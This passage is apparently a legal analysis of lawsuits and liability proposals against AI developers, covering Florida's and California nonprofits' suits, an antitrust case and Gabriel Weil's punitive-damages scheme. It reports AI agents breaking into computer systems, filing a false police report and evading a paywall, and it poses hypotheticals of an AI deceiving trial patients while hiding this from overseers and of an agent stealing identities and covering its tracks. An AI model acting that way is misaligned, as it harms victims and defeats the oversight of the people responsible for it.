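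The Supreme Court's practical reasons apply to any judge. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that federal judges "lack the scientific, economic, and technological resources" of an agency. They cannot commission studies or seek public comment on a draft rule, and they see only the evidence the parties present. A state judge in Highlands County faces the same limits and probably has fewer staff.

Florida asks for approval by a third party rather than for safety standards written by the judge. But the judge would still have to choose the third party or say how to choose it, and decide what it must test and how much risk is acceptable. The order would also have to define what counts as a new model. OpenAI updates ChatGPT often, and an order that covered every update could block repairs to the faults Florida complains of, while one that covered only large training runs would miss improvements made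 by other means. Judges have overseen prisons and school systems for years with the help of court-appointed experts, but in those cases they could usually draw on established professional standards.

The Illinois judge had a simpler task because, once he found the landfill dangerous, he could order SCA to close it and remove the waste, and anyone could check whether SCA had complied. The AI equivalent would be an order to stop all training above a certain size. A judge could enforce that more easily than an order to train safely, but it would impose a much heavier burden before trial on a company that Florida valued at over $850 billion.

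Geography also limits the order. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and does not have to train its models in Florida. The state based the court's jurisdiction on ChatGPT's millions of Florida users, which is a good basis for claims about what happened to those users but a weaker one for controlling experiments in another state on a model that no Floridian has used. A court with power over a company can sometimes order it to act elsewhere, but the Constitution restricts how far one state may impose its policies on the others. In a 1996 case about repainted cars, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW to change its lawful conduct in other states.

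Florida has more freedom to set conditions for doing business within its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all of the pigs came from other states. Florida might similarly be able to bar OpenAI from offering a model there unless a third party had approved its safeguards. OpenAI could then accept the condition everywhere or withdraw from a state with about 7 percent of the American population. If it withdrew, Floridians would be hardly any safer from a catastrophe, because a model that escaped its developer's control in California could still harm them. A sales condition would also not cover models that OpenAI uses only internally.

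Any order would also bind only OpenAI, which is the same weakness as in the Denver resident's suit. Unlike a federal plaintiff, Florida does not have to prove that an order would redress its injury, but a judge weighing the public interest would probably consider that the order would leave OpenAI's rivals unbound. Pusateri's remark about industry-wide rules was self-interested, but it raised a real problem.

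On October 14, eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These claims resemble the allegations in Florida's June complaint more than its fears of extinction. If Florida and these eight states all won injunctions, OpenAI might have to follow nine sets of safety terms, written by judges who had heard different evidence and had no duty to agree.

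## Advocacy groups against five AI companies: California's unfair competition law

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco judge to stop five companies from developing more capable AI. The groups cannot sue for the public as an attorney general can, so they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a private plaintiff seek an order against an unlawful business practice, even if the law that forbids the practice gives that plaintiff no right to sue.

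Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) counts seven legal entities among the defendants. The best known of the four groups is Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. The others are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

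### The order the groups want

The groups attack five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
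- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the order would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of November 12, 2026. It would also bar them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

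Florida's request is milder, since OpenAI could keep developing models once a third party approves its safeguards. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The freeze that Hetzscholdt describes has no such condition, although a California judge can lift an injunction if the facts change.

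As in Florida, the judge would have to define which models the order covers. "More capable" is vague, because a new model might be better than the old one at chemistry and worse at writing. The freeze would also leave today's agents in use, even though they are the ones that have been breaking into computers. It makes sense only if the main danger comes from later models, as the groups believe it does. They wrote that today's frontier systems are "the least capable they will ever be".

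### A statute that borrows other laws

The law firm Steptoe's *California’s Unfair Competition Law and Consumers Legal Remedies Act 2025 Annual Overview* (2026) called the two laws in its title "perhaps the most significant state-level consumer protection statutes" in the country. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff can prove that a practice is unlawful by showing that it violates some other law. The Unfair Competition Law treats that violation as a separate wrong and lets a court forbid it. In 1998, for example, the California Supreme Court allowed a private company to sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law against such sales gave private parties no right to sue.

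The groups borrow the law of public nuisance. California's nuisance statute covers anything injurious to health or that obstructs the free use of property. Swenson reported the groups' claim that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

Borrowing may also help the groups avoid the special-injury rule, which normally stops private plaintiffs from suing over a nuisance that affects everyone alike. They can argue that their suit is over an unlawful business practice, for which the Unfair Competition Law has its own standing test. A judge might reply that they cannot escape a limit on nuisance suits by changing the name of the claim. If they get past that rule, they would have a better chance of arguing nuisance in California than in Oklahoma, because in 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three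 companies pay to remove lead paint from homes.

The borrowed law has to fit each practice. For the hacking claim, the groups could borrow California's computer crime law, but it applies to someone who knowingly enters a system without permission, and the groups themselves allege that OpenAI discovered its agents' July break-in only days later. Nuisance avoids that problem because it doesn't require a deliberate intrusion. The groups need nuisance even more for the claims about general intelligence and self-improvement, since no California statute forbids building either kind of system.

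The groups also say the practices are unfair, a claim that does not require a violation of another law. California's appeals courts disagree about what unfair means. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, while others require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a policy that lawmakers have adopted. The weighing test would suit the groups better because a judge could weigh the benefits of a new model against a small chance of an enormous loss.

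The Unfair Competition Law also suits unrealized risks because it allows an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, so a court need not wait for a company to finish building the system it has announced. A private plaintiff can't get damages, only an injunction or the return of money the defendant took, and the groups have not asked for damages. It therefore doesn't matter that no developer could pay for a catastrophe, or that no one has yet suffered a catastrophic loss that a court could value. A judge would decide the case without a jury.

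### The executives' warnings as evidence

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with what AI agents have already done. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the groups list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The groups then discuss what the companies' leaders have said about the future.

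Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk of SpaceX compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that AI as capable as humans could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more restrained and spoke of "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence". The groups also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

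The companies can hardly dismiss their own leaders as unreliable, but the statements vary in strength as evidence. Only Amodei's includes a probability, a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," which could mean many things short of extinction. If one-hundredth of that 25 percent stood for extinction, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 400, but a judge would have no basis for choosing that fraction over another.

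The quotation from Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, is weaker evidence. The groups quote him as announcing in June 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* gives a fuller version, in which Altman said AI would "sort of" lead to the end of the world. The essay is by a Hawaii resident who had asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state, and even that resident thought Altman was probably joking. He made the remark six months before OpenAI was founded, so its lawyers could object that he was not speaking for the company. The groups would do better to question him under oath about what he believes now.

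Even a sincere warning shows only that a company knew of a danger, not that continuing to develop AI is illegal. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control failures persuasive but objects that the groups treat an incomplete understanding of AI as if it were an inability to control it. Nobody can predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and society allows them because people can assess and manage the risks. That comparison partly supports the groups, since a regulator must approve a new airliner or drug before the public uses it, and no American regulator does the same for AI development.

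The warnings could matter most if the groups ask for a temporary injunction. California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Extinction is the worst possible harm, but the groups would still need some real prospect of winning, and they would have to explain why the danger falls in the months before trial rather than later. A ruling that relied heavily on the warnings could also discourage executives from giving them, much as the threat of a negligence suit gives a developer a reason not to investigate.

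### Money lost on a feared harm

Until 2004, anyone, injured or not, could sue on behalf of the public under the Unfair Competition Law. Some lawyers used this to sue garages, restaurants and other small businesses over trivial violations and demand settlements. In November of that year, California voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and to have "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice.

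A Californian who merely fears extinction would fail this test because they have lost no money or property. But in a 2011 case about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.," the California Supreme Court said that even a trifling loss was enough. An advocacy group can try to meet the requirement by showing that it spent money responding to the practice.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) is the leading case on that argument. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy meant to stop doctors in its network from sending patients to providers outside it. The association said that Aetna was threatening to expel doctors who did so. The association could not rely on its members' losses, because the California Supreme Court had ruled that an association suing under this law must have lost something itself. So it pointed to the 200 to 250 hours its staff had spent investigating the policy,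 advising doctors and trying to get Aetna to change course.

Two lower courts thought this was not enough, but the California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The association paid its staff and could not use the time they spent on Aetna's policy for other work. The justices set limits to keep groups from creating an injury in order to sue. The group must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the group must have spent the resources on something other than preparing the lawsuit.

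According to Swenson, the four groups claim this kind of loss, saying they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the "acute harms threatened" by each company's advancing models. That claim follows *Aetna* closely, but they will need records to prove the diversion. The Alliance for Secure AI regularly warns about AI, so it will have to show what else it would have done with the money. Heat Initiative plainly had other work, but it must explain how the practices it attacks threaten its mission of protecting children online. Public Citizen's mission is broad enough to cover almost any dangerous product. The suit could probably continue even if only one of the four groups qualified.

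If *Aetna* applies, the groups can get a hearing without first proving how likely a catastrophe is, because their injury is the staff time they have already spent. Judges rejected much the same argument in *Clapper* and in the Colorado case about the sterilizing plant. The probability of a catastrophe would still matter later, when the groups had to prove that the companies' conduct is a nuisance or unfair.

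The companies could reply by citing the text of Proposition 64, which says voters wanted to stop lawyers from suing without a client who had been injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". The U.S. Supreme Court has tightened those requirements for advocacy groups since *Aetna*, so the companies may argue that California should tighten its own. A San Francisco trial judge would have to reject that argument if it contradicted *Aetna*, but the California Supreme Court could accept it.

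### What would happen in federal court

The Supreme Court tightened the standing rules for advocacy groups in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Anti-abortion doctors and medical associations had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The associations said they had spent time and money on studies, petitions to the agency and public education. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous Court that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's action.

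The associations had relied on a 1982 ruling that allowed a fair housing group to sue an apartment owner. The owner's staff had falsely told the group's Black employee that no apartments were available, but had told a white colleague the truth. Kavanaugh explained that the lies had directly interfered with the group's counseling service for people looking for homes. The AI groups would have a comparable federal claim if, for example, an agent had broken into Public Citizen's computers and disrupted its work. Research and campaigning about the danger of AI would probably not be enough to support one.

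The companies might therefore prefer federal court, but moving the case there would be difficult and gain them little. A defendant can move a case from state to federal court only if the plaintiff could have filed it there. One basis for doing so is that the two sides come from different states, but a defendant normally can't use it when sued in its home state, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The other is that the claim depends on federal law. OpenAI tried that argument in Florida and failed, and the San Francisco groups rely on a California statute.

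If a federal judge did accept the case, the groups' lack of standing would not end it, because federal law requires a judge who finds no jurisdiction over a case from state court to send it back. The party that moves a case to federal court also has to show that the court can hear it. To stay there, the companies would have to argue that the groups had been injured, which they would then have to deny in order to win. Moving the case could still delay it by several months, which could help a company that wants to keep training models.

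### Defenses the companies may raise

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from a defendant as of November 13, and neither had been reported by early December. California gives defendants 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so no answer was due before December 12. The defenses below are therefore predictions.

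A California judge can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of policy. In 2007 an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to hear a suit over nursing home staffing levels, which the state health department already regulated. This may be the companies' best defense, since a freeze on frontier AI is about as large a question of economic policy as a trial judge could face. The groups can answer that no agency has the power to order a freeze, so no regulator could take up the matter if the judge declined. The companies would then point to the state legislature, which in 2025 chose to make frontier developers publish their safety plans and did not forbid them to build anything. That law is not a complete defense, because it does not clearly permit whatever a developer discloses.

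Musk's AI company has already made a free-speech argument against a different California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and the company appealed, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* expects the result to depend on how strict a First Amendment test the appeals judges apply. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which represents the groups in San Francisco, filed a brief defending the law. A victory for Musk's company would help the defendants only a little, because the data law makes a developer publish information, whereas the freeze would stop it from building a system. The defendants would have to persuade a judge that training a model is itself a form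 of expression. In the Garcia case, the Florida judge was not prepared at that early stage to treat even a chatbot's output as speech.

**Federal law.** The companies, like OpenAI in Florida, have no obvious federal statute to rely on. The Trump administration has avoided large-scale regulation because of competition with China, and the companies may argue that a state court should not decide how fast the country competes. A president's policy does not displace state law as a statute would, but it might make a judge more cautious. Swenson noted that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could lead Congress to act. A federal law might give the groups some of what they want but also end their suit.

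**Causation.** Each company can deny that its own conduct made the groups spend anything. Every incident at the start of the complaint involves a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX will say the groups want to freeze them for what their competitors' systems did. California courts hold a company liable under this law only for practices in which it took part. The groups can reply that all five companies are trying to build more capable systems, but that argument relies on the general danger of AI rather than on the break-ins, which are their best evidence.

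### A suit against slowing down

Two months earlier, AI users in Florida and California had sued four of the same companies for the opposite reason. They claimed that the companies' public agreement to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development together, illegally restrained competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reported that four subscribers filed the suit in federal court. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, but not Meta, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

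The subscribers can establish standing more easily than someone who fears extinction. A customer who pays for a product and gets a worse one because competitors agreed to hold back has lost money, the most familiar injury in federal court. The subscribers would still have to prove that the agreement slowed the companies down and that they got less for their money as a result.

Safety may not be a good defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court reviewed a professional society's rule that kept engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not reject that choice for itself. AI companies can argue that a pause to develop safeguards is different from an agreement about prices, but their case for slowing frontier development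 also depends on the claim that competition makes their product more dangerous.

A court order would avoid much of this problem. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they make, and a company that obeys an injunction it opposed has not made such an agreement. An executive who wants everyone to slow down might therefore face less antitrust risk from losing the case in San Francisco than from settling it, since a settlement would require five competitors to agree on what none of them will build.

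## Punitive damages for near misses: Gabriel Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, would let companies keep building more capable AI but make them pay for the catastrophes they risk. No one can collect damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and perhaps no one could collect if it did. But a dangerous AI system may well hurt someone on a smaller scale first. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the victims of such a near miss should receive compensation for their own injuries plus punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the developer risked. Because the plaintiffs would have ordinary injuries, they would have standing and could complete a tort claim while courts could still make the developer pay.

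### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces patients into taking part and hides this from the people overseeing the trial. The drug makes the patients ill, and they sue. The developer is lucky in a way, because a system that would deceive people to complete one trial might have pursued a more ambitious goal and done far more harm.

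Weil (2024) gives figures for this example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Suppose that 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 patients would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

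Not every injury says as much about the danger of a catastrophe, so Weil does not always divide the money in proportion to the harm. His formula, set out in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, as

*S = N × CP/CT × EP/EA*

- *N* is the expected harm from uninsurable risks, meaning disasters so large that no insurer and no defendant could pay for them.
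- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *CT* is all the harm the system could be expected to do on a scale that someone could pay for. Dividing one by the other gives the plaintiff's share.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If a precaution that halves the expected injury also halves that risk, *EP* is 1. If it reduces the risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

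Suppose a system causes two injuries of equal cost. It tricks one patient into joining a trial and gives another the wrong dose because of an arithmetic mistake. If *EP* is 0.9 for the deception and 0.1 for the mistake, the average is 0.5. The deceived patient then gets 90 percent of *N* and the other gets 10 percent. The developer still pays *N* in total, but most of it goes to the victim of the behavior that could have led to a catastrophe.

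Estimating *N* is the hard part. Weil suggests that experts list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe and test it for each one. For each catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing it and the chance that it would do so if capable. Multiplying the two chances by the size of the harm and adding up the results gives a minimum for *N*, since the experts may have missed some of the ways. The jury would have to use the risk that a reasonable developer would have seen when it trained or deployed the system, not the risk apparent after the accident.

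### An award of $80 billion

To see how large these awards might be, suppose that deploying a model carries a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that the court values each life at $10 million, about the figure that American regulators use. The expected loss is $8 billion.

An award of $8 billion would be enough only if every such deployment led to a successful suit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay only $800 million per deployment, a tenth of the loss it risks, so the award must be $80 billion. Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, made the general argument in 1998 that a wrongdoer who pays for only one harm in ten should pay ten times as much for that one.

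Weil's formula includes this tenfold increase if *CT* is the harm the developer could expect before deployment, because that average includes the nine deployments that lead to no suit. But he also writes that a jury could estimate *CT* by adding up the harm the system has actually done, which would omit the increase, as his clinical trial example does. In that example, the patients share $2 billion, which is too little to deter the developer properly unless such an accident was nearly certain.

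Even if the multiplier is right, the developer has to be able to pay the award. The $500 billion developer in the earlier example could pay in full only if the chance of extinction was no more than about 1 in 1.6 million per deployment. At 1 in 1,000, the award would be $800 trillion. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil acknowledged that a high enough risk would make the award too big to collect.

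Developers would still face a much stronger threat than they do now. A one in ten chance of losing $500 billion is an expected cost of $50 billion, whereas their current expected liability for extinction is zero. But a developer above the limit would save nothing by cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, since it would lose everything either way. The proposal therefore works best for remote risks, while many of the warnings from AI executives are about large ones.

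In almost every state, no one can recover damages for what a life was worth to the person who lost it. The estate can usually recover for losses before the death, such as hospital bills, and close relatives can recover for their own losses afterwards. A quick and painless extinction would cause neither kind of loss, so a court that applied these rules strictly would set the damages at zero. Weil doubts that any court would do so, but he wants state legislatures to change the rule.

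### Recklessness and the Constitution

With $2 million in actual harm, an $80 billion punitive award would be 40,000 times the compensation. State law and the federal Constitution are both obstacles to such an award.

States generally allow punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil expects plaintiffs could rarely prove either after an AI accident, and he wants courts or legislatures to drop the requirement. Ramakrishnan thinks existing law already allows punitive damages in the worst cases. He says a developer would "invite a punitive damages award" if it defended the release of a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger.

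The executives' warnings would help to prove that a developer knew of a danger. But recklessness usually means ignoring a substantial risk, and a judge might not think that 1 in 10 million is substantial. The recklessness requirement may therefore exclude developers whose risks are small enough to pay for, leaving those whose risks are too large to pay for. Some states also cap punitive damages. Florida generally limits them to the greater of $500,000 and three times the compensation, which would be $6 million here.

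The Supreme Court has held that a grossly excessive punitive award violates due process. The decision most favorable to Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, had used a worthless deed to cast doubt on another company's rights to a piece of land in West Virginia, hoping to pay less in royalties. The jury awarded $19,000 in actual damages, the cost of defeating the false claim, and $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. The Court upheld the award. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for three of the six justices in the majority, thought it proper to consider the harm the scheme would have done if it had succeeded. He repeated a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and hits only a $10 pair of glasses. Ten dollars would compensate the owner, but a jury could reasonably award thousands to teach the man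 to be careful.

The man with the gun is responsible for a near miss in exactly Weil's sense, but two later decisions make *TXO* much harder to use.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against its customers, exposing them to a judgment far larger than their policy covered. A Utah court approved $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court reversed, writing that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. It left room for a higher ratio when a particularly outrageous act causes only a small economic loss, which might describe some AI accidents. But it also dismissed the argument that justifies the tenfold increase. The Utah court had relied on testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most 1 of every 50,000 cases, and Justice Anthony Kennedy replied that this had little to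 do with the harm to these customers.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an even bigger obstacle. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Five justices held that a jury cannot punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the suit, although it can consider that harm when deciding how badly the defendant behaved. Justice Stephen Breyer added that when the Court had allowed juries to consider potential harm, it meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Weil's proposal would base punitive damages almost entirely on potential harm to other people.

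Suppose 20 plaintiffs share the $2 million. If a court counted each plaintiff's possible death at the full $10 million, the potential harm to them would be $200 million, and a nine-to-one ratio would allow $1.8 billion in punitive damages. This is a hundred times what the same ratio would allow for the actual harm, but only about 2 percent of $80 billion. If the court instead multiplied each death by its 1 in 10 million probability, the potential harm would be $1 per plaintiff.

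These limits are somewhat flexible. Oregon's highest court upheld the award to the smoker's widow a second time, on other grounds, and the U.S. Supreme Court let it stand in 2009, although it was about 97 times the compensation. Weil also argues that a statute would give developers fair notice of what they might owe, and fair notice is one of the Court's main concerns. But it would not resolve Breyer's objection about people outside the case.

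A legislature might do better to have the state charge the developer for the risk, separately from the plaintiffs' damages. Weil suggests a partial version of this, in which some of the punitive damages go into an AI safety fund. That would also avoid giving 20 people $4 billion each. However, the developer could still challenge the size of the charge, because the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

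### The case for strict liability

A court can award punitive damages only if the injured person first wins an ordinary tort claim. Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Weil thinks AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and goals meet this test, but he does not expect courts to agree unless their view of AI changes.

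The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents might change it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, used the break-in to argue for strict liability, since some risk to computer networks would remain however careful developers were. He acknowledged that strict liability has traditionally covered bodily injury and property damage, not stolen data.

Ramakrishnan sees two further difficulties. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, which is why it has not covered gun makers. And as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities, the activity will become harder to call uncommon. The first difficulty is smaller when a developer runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, because the developer is then the user.

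The deeper disagreement is over whether negligence law can reach the decision to build or release a model. Weil argues that courts ask narrow questions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. He expects them to ask, similarly, whether a developer followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built such a system. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil makes the same argument in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, about behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In such cases, Weil believes, a court could not name any reasonable precaution that the developer had failed to take.

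Ramakrishnan replies that the missing precaution could be not releasing the model. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company could be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying its model's behavior was impossible to prevent. Each had said that it took reasonable care.

This is a good answer when a model was plainly too dangerous to release. It is weaker when the developer did everything experts recommended, because a jury could find that the developer was careful even if a serious risk remained. Weil thinks the developer should still pay for that risk.

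Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about the effect on useful AI. A developer under strict liability would pay for all of a model's harms, while the public gets many of its benefits, so the developer might withhold a capability that does more good than harm. Weil would offset this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help. If a programmer asks for code that a criminal could also use, a subsidized developer would still save money by refusing.

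Ramakrishnan's other main objection is Shavell's point that a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes may take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent chance of $5 trillion in damage. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the less dangerous one.

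Weil's punitive damages would largely remove this problem if courts allowed them. The expected loss is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the more dangerous one, so a near miss would cost the developer five times as much if it had chosen the more dangerous release. Strict liability without those damages would still have the problem.

Other scholars favor a mixture of rules. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that negligence, product liability and strict liability should each govern different kinds of AI harm. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would choose the rule based on who can reduce the risk that remains after reasonable care and who can insure it. Logue's approach supports Weil only in part, because a frontier developer can reduce the risk of a catastrophe better than anyone else but cannot insure the uninsurable risks that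 concern Weil.

### The Rhode Island bills

Rhode Island legislators have tried to enact the strict liability part of Weil's plan. He helped design a 2025 bill, SB 358, and defended it in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) with the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may not be able to identify a precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, said that the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI", according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*.

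A similar House bill followed in February 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, for conduct by its system that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. The rule would not apply if the user, or a company that had modified the system, had intended the conduct or carelessly caused it. The developer could not argue in its defense that a machine has no state of mind.

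A developer could, however, escape liability by showing that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. This defense would also defeat ordinary tort claims, so in that respect the bill would protect developers more than current law does. The bill does not mention punitive damages or near misses, and the plaintiff would still have to show an injury.

Neither bill made much progress. A Senate committee recommended holding SB 358 for further study on March 18, 2025, less than a month after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). BillTrack50 records the same recommendation for the House bill on March 26, 2026. Bills held for further study in Rhode Island often go no further.

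Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many of the state legislators he had talked to were afraid to oppose the technology lobby. He is no more hopeful that judges will adopt his proposal for punitive damages, since they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell. He thinks the best chance would come if the public demanded strong action on AI, because making companies pay for the risks they create would then look moderate next to a ban.

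### Gap-filler or centerpiece

Weil wrote his *Centerpiece* article in reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had given tort law a "subsidiary" role in which it fills the gap until regulation arrives and supports regulation afterwards. Weil would instead make liability the main tool and use regulation for what liability can't reach. He argues that to write good rules, a regulator has to know both how large the danger is and which precautions would reduce it. A jury needs to know only how large the danger is, and it decides after seeing how the system failed. Regulators can make companies follow known safety practices, but no one yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe, so Weil wants companies to have a financial reason to find out.

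Weil added in his 2025 essay that liability works even when experts disagree about the risks, because it responds to actual injuries. This is true of compensation but not of punitive damages for near misses, which would require the jury to estimate the risk that experts disagree about.

Dean Ball (2025), a writer on AI policy, complains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* of the "casino dynamics" of tort cases and doubts that judges and juries can decide highly technical questions well. He would rather let AI companies and their customers divide ordinary risks by contract, or shield companies from suits if they meet industry standards. He accepts that contracts would probably not cover catastrophes, but he thinks liability does little to prevent them either, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. This objection applies less to Weil's proposal than to ordinary liability,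 because a manager would find it harder to ignore an $80 billion award over a small accident, at least once a court had made one.

Weil argues that juries need to be right only on average, because a developer responds to the award it expects. But a company can't pay more than it has, so the amount it expects to pay can be lower than the average award. Suppose the right award is $400 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $40 billion or $760 billion. The average award is right, but a company worth $500 billion would pay only $270 billion on average.

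A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula in which damages rise with the number of items a case meets on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that many items are matters of degree and that nothing justifies giving them equal weight. He would accept a simple formula written by a legislature if its inputs were easy to estimate, but he does not think anyone knows how to write one yet.

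### Hidden warnings and missing ones

A developer could also respond to Weil's rule by preventing small accidents without reducing the large danger. Weil calls this "a failure mode I'm worried about". His formula is meant to make this unprofitable by raising the punitive damages for each small accident as such accidents become rarer, but that works only up to what the company can pay.

Suppose the developer facing the $80 billion award reduces the chance of a successful suit from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 without making extinction less likely. The award would have to rise to $800 billion to keep the expected payment at $8 billion, but a developer worth $500 billion could pay no more than $500 billion. Its expected payment would fall to $5 billion, or to nothing if it prevented every small accident.

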